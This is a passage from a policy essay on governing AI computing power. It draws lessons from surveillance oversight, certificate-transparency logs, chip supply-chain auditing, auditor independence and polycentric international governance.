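In 2004 the FBI sent Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, a letter demanding a customer's records and forbidding him to mention it. The FBI can issue these letters, called national security letters, without a judge's approval. Merrill sued, at first under a pseudonym, and could not speak freely about what the FBI had wanted until 2015.

The USA Freedom Act made gag orders easier to challenge. If a company that receives a national security letter objects to the gag, the government has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold it. The FBI must also review old gags at set points to decide whether they are still needed. In 2016 Yahoo became the first company to publish letters under the new rules, and others followed. Companies may publish how many secret demands they receive, but only in bands such as 0 to 499. Twitter sued for the right to publish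 exact numbers and lost.

These changes made some old demands public, so the remedy has partly worked. But it depends on a company choosing to object or on the FBI reviewing its own secrecy. The person whose records the FBI obtained often does not know there is anything to challenge.

A cloud regulator would need far fewer gag orders. Customers could know from the start that providers verify their ownership and report their total use, just as taxpayers know that their employers report their wages. Secrecy would make sense for a particular investigation into smuggling. A statute could end each gag order after a year unless a judge renewed it, and require the provider to notify the customer once the order expired.

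### Overseers who can be dismissed

The oversight board's 2014 report is the best example of an independent body changing a secret programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Its staff kept working, and supporters of renewal now cite some of the figures in their 2026 report on Section 702. But it was a staff report and contained no findings that a full board had voted on.

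Two of the dismissed members sued. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) says that the president fired them without cause and that the outcome could affect other agencies. The board was originally part of the president's own office, and the law said its members served at his pleasure. In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency and removed that phrase, but did not add a sentence forbidding dismissal. The dispute is about whether Congress meant the deletion to protect members from being fired. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had criticized the NSA's safeguards 16 years earlier, ruled the dismissals unlawful, and the government appealed. In mid-November 2026 the members' lawyer was still arguing to an appeals court panel that the deletion showed an intent to protect them, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing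 By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

A clearer statute might not have protected them. In December 2025 the same appeals court held that Congress cannot constitutionally stop a president from removing members of the National Labor Relations Board without cause (Mondaq, *The NLRB In April 2026*, 2026). When that article was published, the Supreme Court was considering whether to overrule the 1935 precedent behind such protections. The surveillance record therefore gives little reason to rely on a ban on dismissal, at least for executive branch officials. Judges are safer because a president cannot remove them.

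An overseer can also be weakened without anyone being fired. IBTimes UK reports that in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and being merged into another division. The FBI said this office was one of those checking every search for an American.

A cloud law could make the operator's power depend on a working overseer. For example, the bureau might lose the right to demand new customer records whenever the oversight board lacked a quorum. A president who wanted the records would then have a reason to keep the board staffed, whoever had the power to dismiss its members. But a Senate majority opposed to the demands could suspend them by refusing to confirm new members. Nobody has tried such a rule in surveillance law, where collection continued while the board had no quorum.

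### Where the comparison fails

Some of the strictest remedies for surveillance abuse are less necessary for compute oversight, because a threshold rule would mostly record companies' chip-hours, while private messages can reveal a person's illnesses, politics and friendships. One such remedy is a warrant requirement for Section 702, which reformers have sought for almost two decades, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). In 2024 the proposal failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Requiring a warrant for every look at a company's monthly compute total would be hard to justify, but it would make sense for IP addresses or payment records, which can identify individual people.

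Oversight of computing power might also cover far fewer parties than surveillance does. A surveillance agency can publish a yearly total without exposing any of 350,000 targets. If only a dozen companies ever crossed a compute threshold, a count of those under investigation could identify one of them to its competitors. The regulator might have to publish such counts late or as ranges, and give the overseer the exact figures.

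Large AI companies can also defend themselves better than the people whose calls the NSA recorded. They know that the rules apply to them, they can afford lawyers, and a court can recognise a leaked training plan as an injury. But they need chips and licences, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Smaller customers have less to fear from disclosure but are less able to object to it.

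Copying surveillance law would help foreign customers the least, because most of its protections are for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that even the warrant reformers want would not cover searches for users outside the United States. Cloud rules fall mainly on foreign companies, so a law that made the same distinction would leave out most of the customers whose records it created. The law would have to give foreign customers the same right to object as Americans.

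Oversight of chip-hours may in practice also help the US government collect private messages. Since 2024 it has been able to use Section 702 to compel at least some data centre operators to assist with surveillance, and the customer register would show which foreign companies rented space in which building. An intelligence agency could use the register to choose its targets and then demand their messages from the same data centre. A statute could forbid this, but enforcing the ban would require an overseer who could see both the register and the list of targets.

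## Auditing the overseer and the hardware it relies on

An auditor who reads every record an operator keeps will still miss whatever the operator left out, as the FBI's auditors missed the filter searches. Compute oversight may have an advantage here, because engineers could build AI chips that reject any command missing from a public log, whereas a phone company can hand over data without leaving a public trace. Auditors would then need to confirm that the log is accurate and that the chips reject unlogged commands, and they would need enough independence to report what they find.

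### A public log of commands

The web already has a log of this kind. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign the certificates, and a thief who steals one authority's key can impersonate any site. In 2011 hackers used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) calls the attack a wake-up call that motivated a system of public logs. The project behind the system, Certificate Transparency, explains how it works:

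1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the site.
2. The authority prepares a draft certificate, which browsers will not accept, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log's server returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches these promises to the finished certificate.
5. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that comes with fewer than two promises.
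6. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and warn owners about certificates they never requested.

Nobody can quietly delete or alter an entry, because each log is a Merkle tree. The server computes a fingerprint of every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one remains. It signs this final fingerprint, called the root. Suppose a log has eight entries and someone wants proof that it contains entry 3. The server supplies the fingerprints of entry 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. The checker combines them with entry 3's fingerprint and should arrive at the signed root. For a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, or about 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

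An operator of AI chips could record each command, such as a new rule or an order to slow a chip, in a public log and send it to the chip with proof that the log contains it. The chip would check the proof and the signatures, and refuse the command if any check failed. This would be stricter than the web's certificate system, in which browsers accept a promise that a certificate will be logged later. It would also work for chips kept offline, because the proof travels with the command. Someone who stole the operator's key could still issue commands, but those commands would have to appear in the public log.

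Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, comes close to this. An iPhone sends its AI requests only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log.

Refusing unlogged commands also removes a difficulty in the FlexHEG design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that it is easy to prove that an approver signed an update, but proving that the approver did not sign one would probably take hardware evidence from every device holding the approver's key. If chips ignore anything that isn't in the log, a secret signature has no effect, so nobody needs to prove that none exists.

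### Keeping the log honest

Whoever controls the log's key could show the public one log and a particular chip another. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, note that an attacker with the keys of one authority and any two logs could defeat Certificate Transparency this way. They propose that independent witnesses also sign every new entry, after checking that it extends the log they have already seen. A browser or chip would accept only entries with enough witness signatures.

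Suppose a chip requires signatures from five of seven witnesses. To show the chip a false log while the public sees the true one, an attacker needs five signatures on each version, or ten in all, so at least three witnesses must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the attack fails unless at least three witnesses are corrupt. Three witnesses could also block every command by refusing to sign, so the threshold matters here as it does for approvers.

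Larger groups of witnesses are harder to corrupt, and they need not be slow. Syta and colleagues calculated that a log with more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 who conspired. On a test network with simulated delays, their prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into roughly 100 bytes. For AI chips, the witnesses could include universities, cloud companies and foreign regulators. They would only have to make sure that a command became public, not judge whether it was wise. The chip's list of witnesses would have to be as hard to change as its list of approvers.

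Someone also has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without asking Cloudflare. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs some of those logs and a monitor that warns its customers about such certificates, but it did not notice these twelve until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that cover numerical addresses, and there were too many certificates to review by hand. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

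The discovery was partly luck. Browsers require logging, but most of the software that looks up internet addresses doesn't, so a dishonest authority could have attacked users of that software without logging anything. A chip that rejects unlogged commands would close that gap, but an improper order could still easily go unnoticed among the logged ones. A company with 100,000 chips that each need a weekly licence would have 5.2 million entries a year to check. Chip owners would need software to filter out routine renewals, and auditors would need to test it.

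An operator can also stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, which a log of commands would not record. The system could log renewal requests and require a signed answer to each within a few days, so that everyone could see any request left unanswered. Searches of data the operator has already collected would need a separate log, which no chip can enforce.

### Orders that have to stay secret

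Investigators who suspect smuggling may want to order a chip to report its location without warning its owner. If the public log included the full order, the owner could read it.

American courts face the same conflict when they approve secret demands for people's data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts. Judges seal many of the orders behind such requests and then forget to unseal them. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, propose that a judge post a commitment to each sealed order on a public ledger, perhaps with the date the seal ends. The agency and the company could then prove in zero knowledge that a data request matches the order. Hundreds of judges could also compute joint statistics, such as how many of them had ordered data from Google more than ten times, without showing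 one another their cases.

The ledger would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures on court orders for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With such a ledger, a company that received one of these orders could have asked for proof that the ledger contained it.

A chip could handle secret orders in a similar way. The operator would log a commitment to the order and an unsealing date, and send the full order only to the chip. The chip would check that the order matched the commitment, and refuse any order with no unsealing date or one more than, say, a year away. Outsiders would know that a secret order existed, but not which chip it concerned. If a sudden rise in sealed entries might alert a smuggler, the operator could post the same number every day and leave most empty.

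However, an operator could let the date pass without opening the commitment. The chip could therefore also require signatures from several independent key holders, confirming that together they can decrypt a copy of the order. They would publish the order when the date arrived.

Secrecy is easier to justify for monitoring a chip than for interfering with it. A law could allow sealed requests for a chip's location but forbid sealed orders to slow or stop it, since the owner cannot challenge a loss of computing power without knowing its cause.

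Even with sealed entries, a judge would still have to assess the merits of each order. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* describes rulings that require judges to make specific findings before they impose secrecy. It adds that in grand jury cases, the filings that would prove compliance will probably stay sealed. Cryptography also cannot detect a bad rule. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* suggests similar methods for courts that apply secret law. But the orders for Americans' phone records followed the surveillance court's secret reading of the Patriot Act, so a proof that they were consistent with it would have succeeded.

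Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot ensure that a ledger matches what happened, because a company can hand over data without recording it. Chips that check the log would remove this weakness for commands, but not for customer records that a cloud provider gives officials. When the paper appeared, MIT News reported that the researchers were looking for federal judges to help build a version for real use.

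### Opening the design

All of this depends on the chip doing what its makers claim. A hidden circuit could skip the log check for one particular signature. To make this harder, Aarne and Petrie suggest basing the security processor on open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Each is a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and checks the signatures on everything else. Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in 2019, and the British non-profit lowRISC manages it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 for use inside their own and others' processors. A security processor is small compared with an AI chip, so a company could publish its design without revealing how the AI chip works.

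Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough. Chipmakers hurry to release new products, and few buyers can judge how secure a chip is. Open projects have small budgets, though governments and philanthropists could easily increase them.

A published design can still contain a backdoor. In the 1970s the NSA helped to shape DES, an American encryption standard, and nobody publicly explained the tables of numbers at its centre. Outsiders suspected a backdoor for years, until researchers found that the tables protected against a form of attack that was not publicly known when the standard appeared. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, probably did have a backdoor. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret value that let them predict its output, and the US standards agency dropped it in 2014, after Snowden's documents pointed to the NSA.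 Both designs were public, but experts could not tell by inspection alone which one to distrust. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers from rival states to justify every choice to one another, and expect some states to accept only a design they helped to create from the beginning.

The sealed enclosure around the chip is the hardest part to audit. Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of software and circuits, but they can prove much less about physical defences. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, only four devices for sale hold the top American rating for such protection, and their makers publish little about how the protection works. This secrecy may hinder attackers, but it also means a foreign government has to trust the manufacturer.

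### Testing what the factory made

A chip can be compromised even if its design is sound. Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage the most serious threat from states, because a state could alter an entire production run at once, whereas editing finished chips one by one would be too expensive.

Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to make tampering with production harder. The manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change, and each major bloc would have its own observer in the factory. A body other than the manufacturer would test every security processor. Random draws would decide which laboratory received each batch and which customer received which finished devices. They would also let security researchers obtain random devices to attack, and reward intelligence agencies for finding ways to compromise production.

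About one finished device in 1,000 would go through much more thorough tests. Engineers would feed these devices unexpected inputs, tamper with them to see whether they disabled themselves, and photograph the circuits of some to compare them with the design. Detailed imaging usually requires removing a chip's layers one at a time, which destroys it. Even if testing destroyed every sampled device, it would add only about 0.1% to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of the laboratories.

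Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance that testers examine at least one is about 63%. The table shows how that chance changes with the size of the attack and the sampling rate.

| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of sampling at least one, testing 1 in 100 |
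|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that testers recognise every compromised device they examine. If they missed half, the 63% would fall to 39%. Ansari reports that the highest level of assurance in one framework for AI audits, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, is not yet feasible. For now, the chance of recognising a well-hidden circuit may be the weaker part of the calculation.

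Sampling works best against attacks that need many devices. A secret frontier training run might need 26,000 compromised devices, and a sample of one in 1,000 devices would have less than a one in 100 billion chance of missing them all. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would miss that device 99.9% of the time.

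Assigning devices to customers at random limits what an operator could do with a hidden switch. If 1,000 devices in a production run of a million contained one, a customer who bought 10,000 devices would receive about ten of them. The operator could not shut down the customer's data centre with ten devices, although ten might be enough to spy on it. Random assignment would also prevent a government that had arranged for a faulty batch from buying the whole batch.

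Neither the manufacturer nor the operator should control the random draw that selects devices for inspection. Each bloc could commit to a secret number, and all of them would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the devices. No bloc could change its number after seeing the others, but one that disliked the total could refuse to reveal its own. The rules would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

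### Parts from rival blocs

Rival states might not trust any single factory, even with observers inside. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could build its own security processor to the same specification. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. If one set of security parts added 5% to the cost of a chip, two would add about 10%.

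This arrangement protects against secret permissions better than against sabotage. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc can disable it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An accidental fault in one processor would also lock the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three processors that decide by majority vote, so two could overrule a sabotaged one. But it might be hard to find a third manufacturer that both blocs consider neutral, and any two manufacturers could collude against the owner. A mistake in the shared specification would also appear in every processor.

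The two processors need a part that compares their outputs, and both blocs must trust whatever protects that part. Aarne and Petrie suggest several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They reject having each bloc build the other's processors, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict its rival's chips. They think the redundant approach suits a world with two mutually suspicious blocs much better than one with five.

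### What makes an auditor independent

An operator who controls the auditors can make sure that nobody acts on the evidence from logs and samples. The auditors' independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, what they can see, and whether they can publish.

An operator of compute oversight should not choose its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Legislators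 could pay for audits of compute oversight with a fee on each controlled chip, though the auditor would then gain whenever the rules covered more chips.

Auditors often need a statute that overrides other secrecy laws to get access. From 2010 the FBI withheld some wiretap and grand jury records from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws restricted their release. The department's lawyers largely agreed with the FBI in 2015, and Congress had to change the law the following year. An auditor of chip controls would need access to the sealed commands, the operator's internal interpretations of its rules, and the designs, as well as the right to take chips from any customer for testing.

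An auditor with full access may still be unable to tell the public what it finds. The CIA's inspector general finished a critical report on the agency's interrogations in 2004, but the public could not read much of it until 2009, after a lawsuit. A law could set a publication date for audit reports and require the operator to persuade a judge before any passage is removed.

Protection from dismissal has proved fragile in the United States for inspectors general as well as for members of the surveillance oversight board. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

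Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has stronger protection. The House of Commons must approve the appointment, which lasts ten years and cannot be renewed, so the holder need not please anyone to win a second term. The salary does not depend on an annual vote. The auditor has a legal right to government documents, chooses what to examine and reports to Parliament, and only a vote of both Houses can lead to removal. But the auditor may not question the merits of government policy. An auditor of compute oversight under the same limit could report that officials had slowed chips in breach of the rules, but not that the rules themselves were abusive.

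The Bureau of Industry and Security already answers to two general auditors, the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO is better protected, because its head serves a single 15-year term and a president cannot simply dismiss him. But it can only recommend changes. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the head of the GAO executive powers, because Congress can remove him. A chip law could probably require that the GAO receive a copy of every command, but letting it block commands by refusing to sign them might be unconstitutional.

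Laws on AI audits can leave out the operators of the oversight system. Illinois SB 315, for example, requires audits of AI developers. Such audits may show whether a company followed its safety rules, but not whether officials applied those rules more harshly to one company than to another. A chip mandate would need its own audit clause that names the auditor and gives it the right to compare how the operator treats similar customers.

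## Dividing oversight among many authorities

An auditor who answers to one government can correct only that government, but AI chips are often subject to several. The company that designed a chip, the company that owns it and the building that houses it may be in three different countries, each with some power over what the chip does. Under polycentric governance, several independent authorities have overlapping powers and check one another. Supporters hope that anyone who captured one authority would still be constrained by the others.

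### Gargantua and the patchwork

In the mid-20th century, many American reformers wanted to merge the cities, counties and special districts around each large city into one metropolitan government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called such a government Gargantua. They agreed that it would suit airports, harbours and mass transit, but expected its long chains of command to make it clumsy in smaller matters, so that residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement. They defended the existing patchwork, which they called polycentric because it had many formally independent centres of decision. They wrote that whether these centres were independent in practice was an empirical question.

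They also argue that for a patchwork of authorities to work, each authority's territory should include whatever it is trying to control, and the people a decision affects should have a say in it. Pasadena could not control its smog alone because the polluted air covered an area far larger than the city. When a city discharges its sewage just below its boundary, the people downstream have no say. The authorities also need a way to settle their conflicts, and sometimes sanctions to enforce the result.

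Elinor Ostrom, the wife of lead author Vincent Ostrom, spent decades testing the article's idea and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In the 1970s her teams studied policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. They found no case in which a large, centralised police department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures. However, metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations provided crime laboratories and radio communication.

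In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers generally produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and were in better repair than those run by government agencies. A comparison of 163 forests found no significant difference in density between the 76 that were officially protected and the 87 that were not. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, forests were denser where users monitored one another more closely.

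These studies were observational, so part of the difference may come from the kind of place where people manage to organise. Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence about which conditions help people cooperate. Participants who could not communicate took even more from a shared resource than economic theory predicted, and letting participants talk to each other reduced how much they took. People also cooperated more when they knew one another's reputations, expected to deal with one another for a long time and had agreed on the penalties themselves, though many real groups still failed.

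The leading AI powers meet some of these conditions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so an agreement between these two governments could cover most of it. They can talk, and each knows the other's record. But a government that expects an early lead in AI to be decisive has less reason to keep a bargain, because it does not expect to need its rival's cooperation for long.

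### Eight principles applied to chips

In 1990 Elinor Ostrom published eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements for sharing resources tended to follow and failed ones tended to break. A later review covered more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported the principles. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends them to AI, including compute, which is a shared resource in the sense that while one person is using a chip, nobody else can.

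The comparison with water is weakest on harm. A farmer who takes too much water leaves his neighbours short, and they notice. A company that trains a dangerous model may take nothing from other chip users, and the people it endangers may not be chip users themselves.

Graduated sanctions, which start very low and rise with repeated offences, carry over well to the oversight of computing power. A data centre that files a report late might get a warning, then a fine, then more frequent inspections and then a ban on buying new chips. Slowing or stopping its chips would be the last resort. An overseer who has only an off-switch may ignore small breaches because shutting down a business over paperwork seems excessive, or may shut it down anyway.

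Nested levels of authority also suit the oversight of computing power. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity, a national regulator can license large clusters, and an international body needs to handle only the training runs that could endanger other countries.

Under the principles, monitors should be users or answer to users. Rival AI companies have a strong motive to catch one another cheating, as farmers do when they share a canal. But they have an equally strong motive to copy one another's methods, so they would have to appoint inspectors jointly instead of inspecting one another directly. These inspectors could expose an operator who harassed one company, but would be less likely to expose a deal that benefited all the companies at the public's expense.

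Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes with officials. Companies that lose access to American chips have little such recourse now, because Congress has exempted the export-control bureau from most of the usual court review. Adding a panel that must rule within a month would be a modest change to the law.

Rules should suit local conditions, and those who benefit more should contribute more. A fee on each controlled chip would roughly match contributions to benefits. But if votes were allocated in proportion to fees, the United States would hold about 75% of them, China 15%, and all other countries combined 10%.

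Governments should respect the right of users to organise. Competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing with each other on limits to training. A country that designs the chips can use its export rules to override a host country's arrangements with its data centres.

Clear boundaries are much harder to draw for AI chips than for an irrigation system with a known set of canals and farms. Cloud customers can rent chips from almost anywhere, and the range of chips that matter changes as engineers learn to train models on slower ones. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical threshold will be imperfect and expect states to monitor and renegotiate it. Whoever changes the threshold decides who comes under oversight, so lobbyists would have reason to try to influence them.

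The principle that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them is the hardest to apply. Garrido-Merchán thinks it most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, where a statute sets them. If chip users wrote the rules, they would have little reason to restrain themselves for the sake of outsiders. If everyone whom AI might harm took part, the group would be the whole world. Gomes cites a count that found only 39 countries hosting public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries had the graphics chips that AI needs. Ansari reports the concern that countries without them have few prospects of influencing AI through rules on compute.

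### One data centre and three governments

Suppose a company based in country B owns a data centre in country A that uses chips designed by a firm in country C. Officials in C suspect that one customer is a front for a military laboratory that C has banned from using its chips. The customer says it is designing drugs.

Each government already has some power over the company. A can send police into the building to copy records or seize machines, and it can cut off the electricity. B can order the company to hand over records that it keeps abroad. The US Congress confirmed this power over American cloud and email providers in 2018, after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. A might forbid the company to comply. The European Union, for example, restricts transfers of personal data based only on a foreign court's order.

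C can threaten to cut the company off from new chips. It can also order the designer to withhold software updates and, if the chips need operating licences, to stop renewing them.

The table shows what happens when C wants to stop the customer and the other two governments believe the customer's story.

| Arrangement | Who may demand records | Who may stop the customer | Result if A and B object |
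|---|---|---|---|
| C alone, through licences in the chips | C | C | The chips stop |
| All three, each able to act alone | Any of them | Any of them | The chips stop |
| All three, with two needed for a stop | Any of them, through A's courts | Any two | The chips keep running, though C can refuse to sell more |
| One treaty body | The body | The body | The body's vote decides, and all three must accept it |

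Replacing one authority with three does not protect the customer if each can act alone. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that dispersing veto power makes "centralised manipulation" harder, but this depends on what the authorities can veto. As with signatures on chips, the customer is safer if one government can veto another's order to stop, but more exposed if each can veto the customer's permission to run.

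Requiring two votes has its own bias, because A gains tax revenue and jobs from the data centre and B wants its company to prosper. Both may therefore refuse to stop a customer who really is a front, outvoting C, which gains nothing from the rental. A treaty body could bring in members with no stake in the data centre, though C would have to trust them with its intelligence.

Sometimes the threat comes from A's own government. Its police can seize the machines to get a dissident's files, whatever the other two governments have agreed. B's company can limit the harm by encrypting the files and keeping the keys outside A.

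Governments that lack a shared procedure can also harm everyone involved, even when each acts within its own law. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, because it feared the owner would move technology out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished most of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

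### Five authorities and one signing key

A rule that two governments must agree to a stop fails in the same way as a divided licence key if C can order the designer to sign firmware that bypasses the rule. Five national authorities with separate laws, budgets and inspectors still amount to one authority if all their orders go through one company's key.

Regulators can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of approving the aircraft, and most other countries' regulators largely accepted the American approval. Many agencies therefore relied on Boeing's account of a new flight-control system. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Each regulator could ban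 the aircraft from its own airspace without Boeing's help. Authorities that can stop a chip only through its designer's key lack even this power to act alone.

Checks by several authorities are also weaker when they all depend on the same source. Suppose five authorities each examine a chip's firmware, and each has a 20% chance of missing a hidden change. If they work separately, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if all five rely on a signed statement from the vendor, and there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted that statement, all five miss the change about 5% of the time.

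The chip industry makes such dependence likely. Nvidia has dominated the design of AI chips, and TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and the competing ones that AMD and Google design. A regulator that bought from several designers would not depend on Nvidia's key, but it would still depend on TSMC's factories.

Concentrated supply also lets one authority absorb the others. Vincent Ostrom's book describes how Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and made neighbouring communities join the city to get its water. Their opposition blocked further projects until Los Angeles agreed to cooperate, and a joint water district then built the Colorado River aqueduct. A country that dominates chip design could likewise make its own oversight a condition of sale. The buyers could form a coalition, but an alternative chip industry would be much harder to build than an aqueduct. China has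 spent more than a decade and tens of billions of dollars trying to build one.

Some tools do not need the vendor's key, such as building inspections and government control of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which could be added to existing data centres and sign their own readings. An authority could buy these from a separate supplier. They would show how hard the chips were working and how much they communicated, but not what they were computing. Rival states could also build and guard neutral data centres together for their most sensitive work. Inside the chip, requiring several approvers to sign new firmware or using security parts from rival blocs would reduce dependence on the vendor.

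### One world body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other treaties to compare a single international body for AI with a collection of smaller ones. One of their two main reasons for centralising is that a strong body has more influence over states. For example, no central authority coordinates environmental treaties, and from 1987 the ozone treaty encouraged the use of refrigerants that were potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this.

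The other reason is cost. Each body needs its own technical experts, who are scarce, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting of many bodies.

But central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to negotiate a 26% tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. A body with strict rules also attracts fewer members, and a failure in a single body affects everything it was responsible for.

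Their example of a successful central body, the World Trade Organization, has since looked weaker. Its rules were so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided anything that might conflict with them. But its appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A chip authority that relied on one court could fail in the same way.

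Dividing oversight could either raise or lower the risk of regulatory capture. Cihon and colleagues point out that a single body gives lobbyists one target, but that many bodies favour powerful interests that can afford to send people to all of them. A company of Nvidia's size could easily lobby five capitals, whereas a university seeking cheaper access to chips could not. Ansari worries more about a single body, warning that central control over compute could help established AI companies, suppress academic and open-source research, and serve authoritarian governments.

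Recent proposals combine the two approaches. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) observes that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate the many existing AI initiatives, and suggests that a network may suit the problem better anyway. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes coordination on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and would let countries differ on the rest.

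The most detailed plan for chips, by Aarne and Petrie, is more centralised. An international body would agree on a trusted design, oversee production, decide which chips the rules covered, and keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an institution somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He hopes that checks built into chips would make it safer to let poorer countries run and adapt freely available models, rather than depend on foreign cloud companies.

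A body that performs all these tasks and can also stop chips would have an unusual power. Alexander Hamilton argued, as Vincent Ostrom recalls, that an organisation of states is not a government unless it can enforce its decisions on individuals. International bodies usually have to ask states to act, which limits the harm they can do. If chips responded to a treaty body's signature, the body could act directly on a company, without the elections or courts that restrain governments.

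The IAEA inspects nuclear programs but leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. This separation can delay sanctions, and any permanent member of the Council can veto them. But it also means that someone who gained control of the inspectors would still have to persuade the Council to impose sanctions.

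Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to search for cheating and report it to the chip body. These reports would help the body detect cheating, but the agencies could also use them to mislead it. In March 2003 the IAEA announced that documents the United States had given it about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. The IAEA could check the evidence independently, but it had no power over what the United States did, and the invasion of Iraq began two weeks later.

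Countries seem more likely to benefit from sharing a technical standard than from sharing the power to stop chips. To check one another's chips, they need compatible equipment but not a single body that decides who may use the chips.

### Shopping around, repeated paperwork and shared blame

When authorities have different rules, people may choose the authority that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would supervise it instead of another federal agency. The Office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to welcome new ones. Countrywide had to sell itself to a bank in 2008, and in 2010 Congress passed a law abolishing the Office.

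AI developers can do something similar by renting chips abroad. Gomes argues that severe restrictions with no legal alternative push users towards smugglers, offshore providers and unaudited channels.

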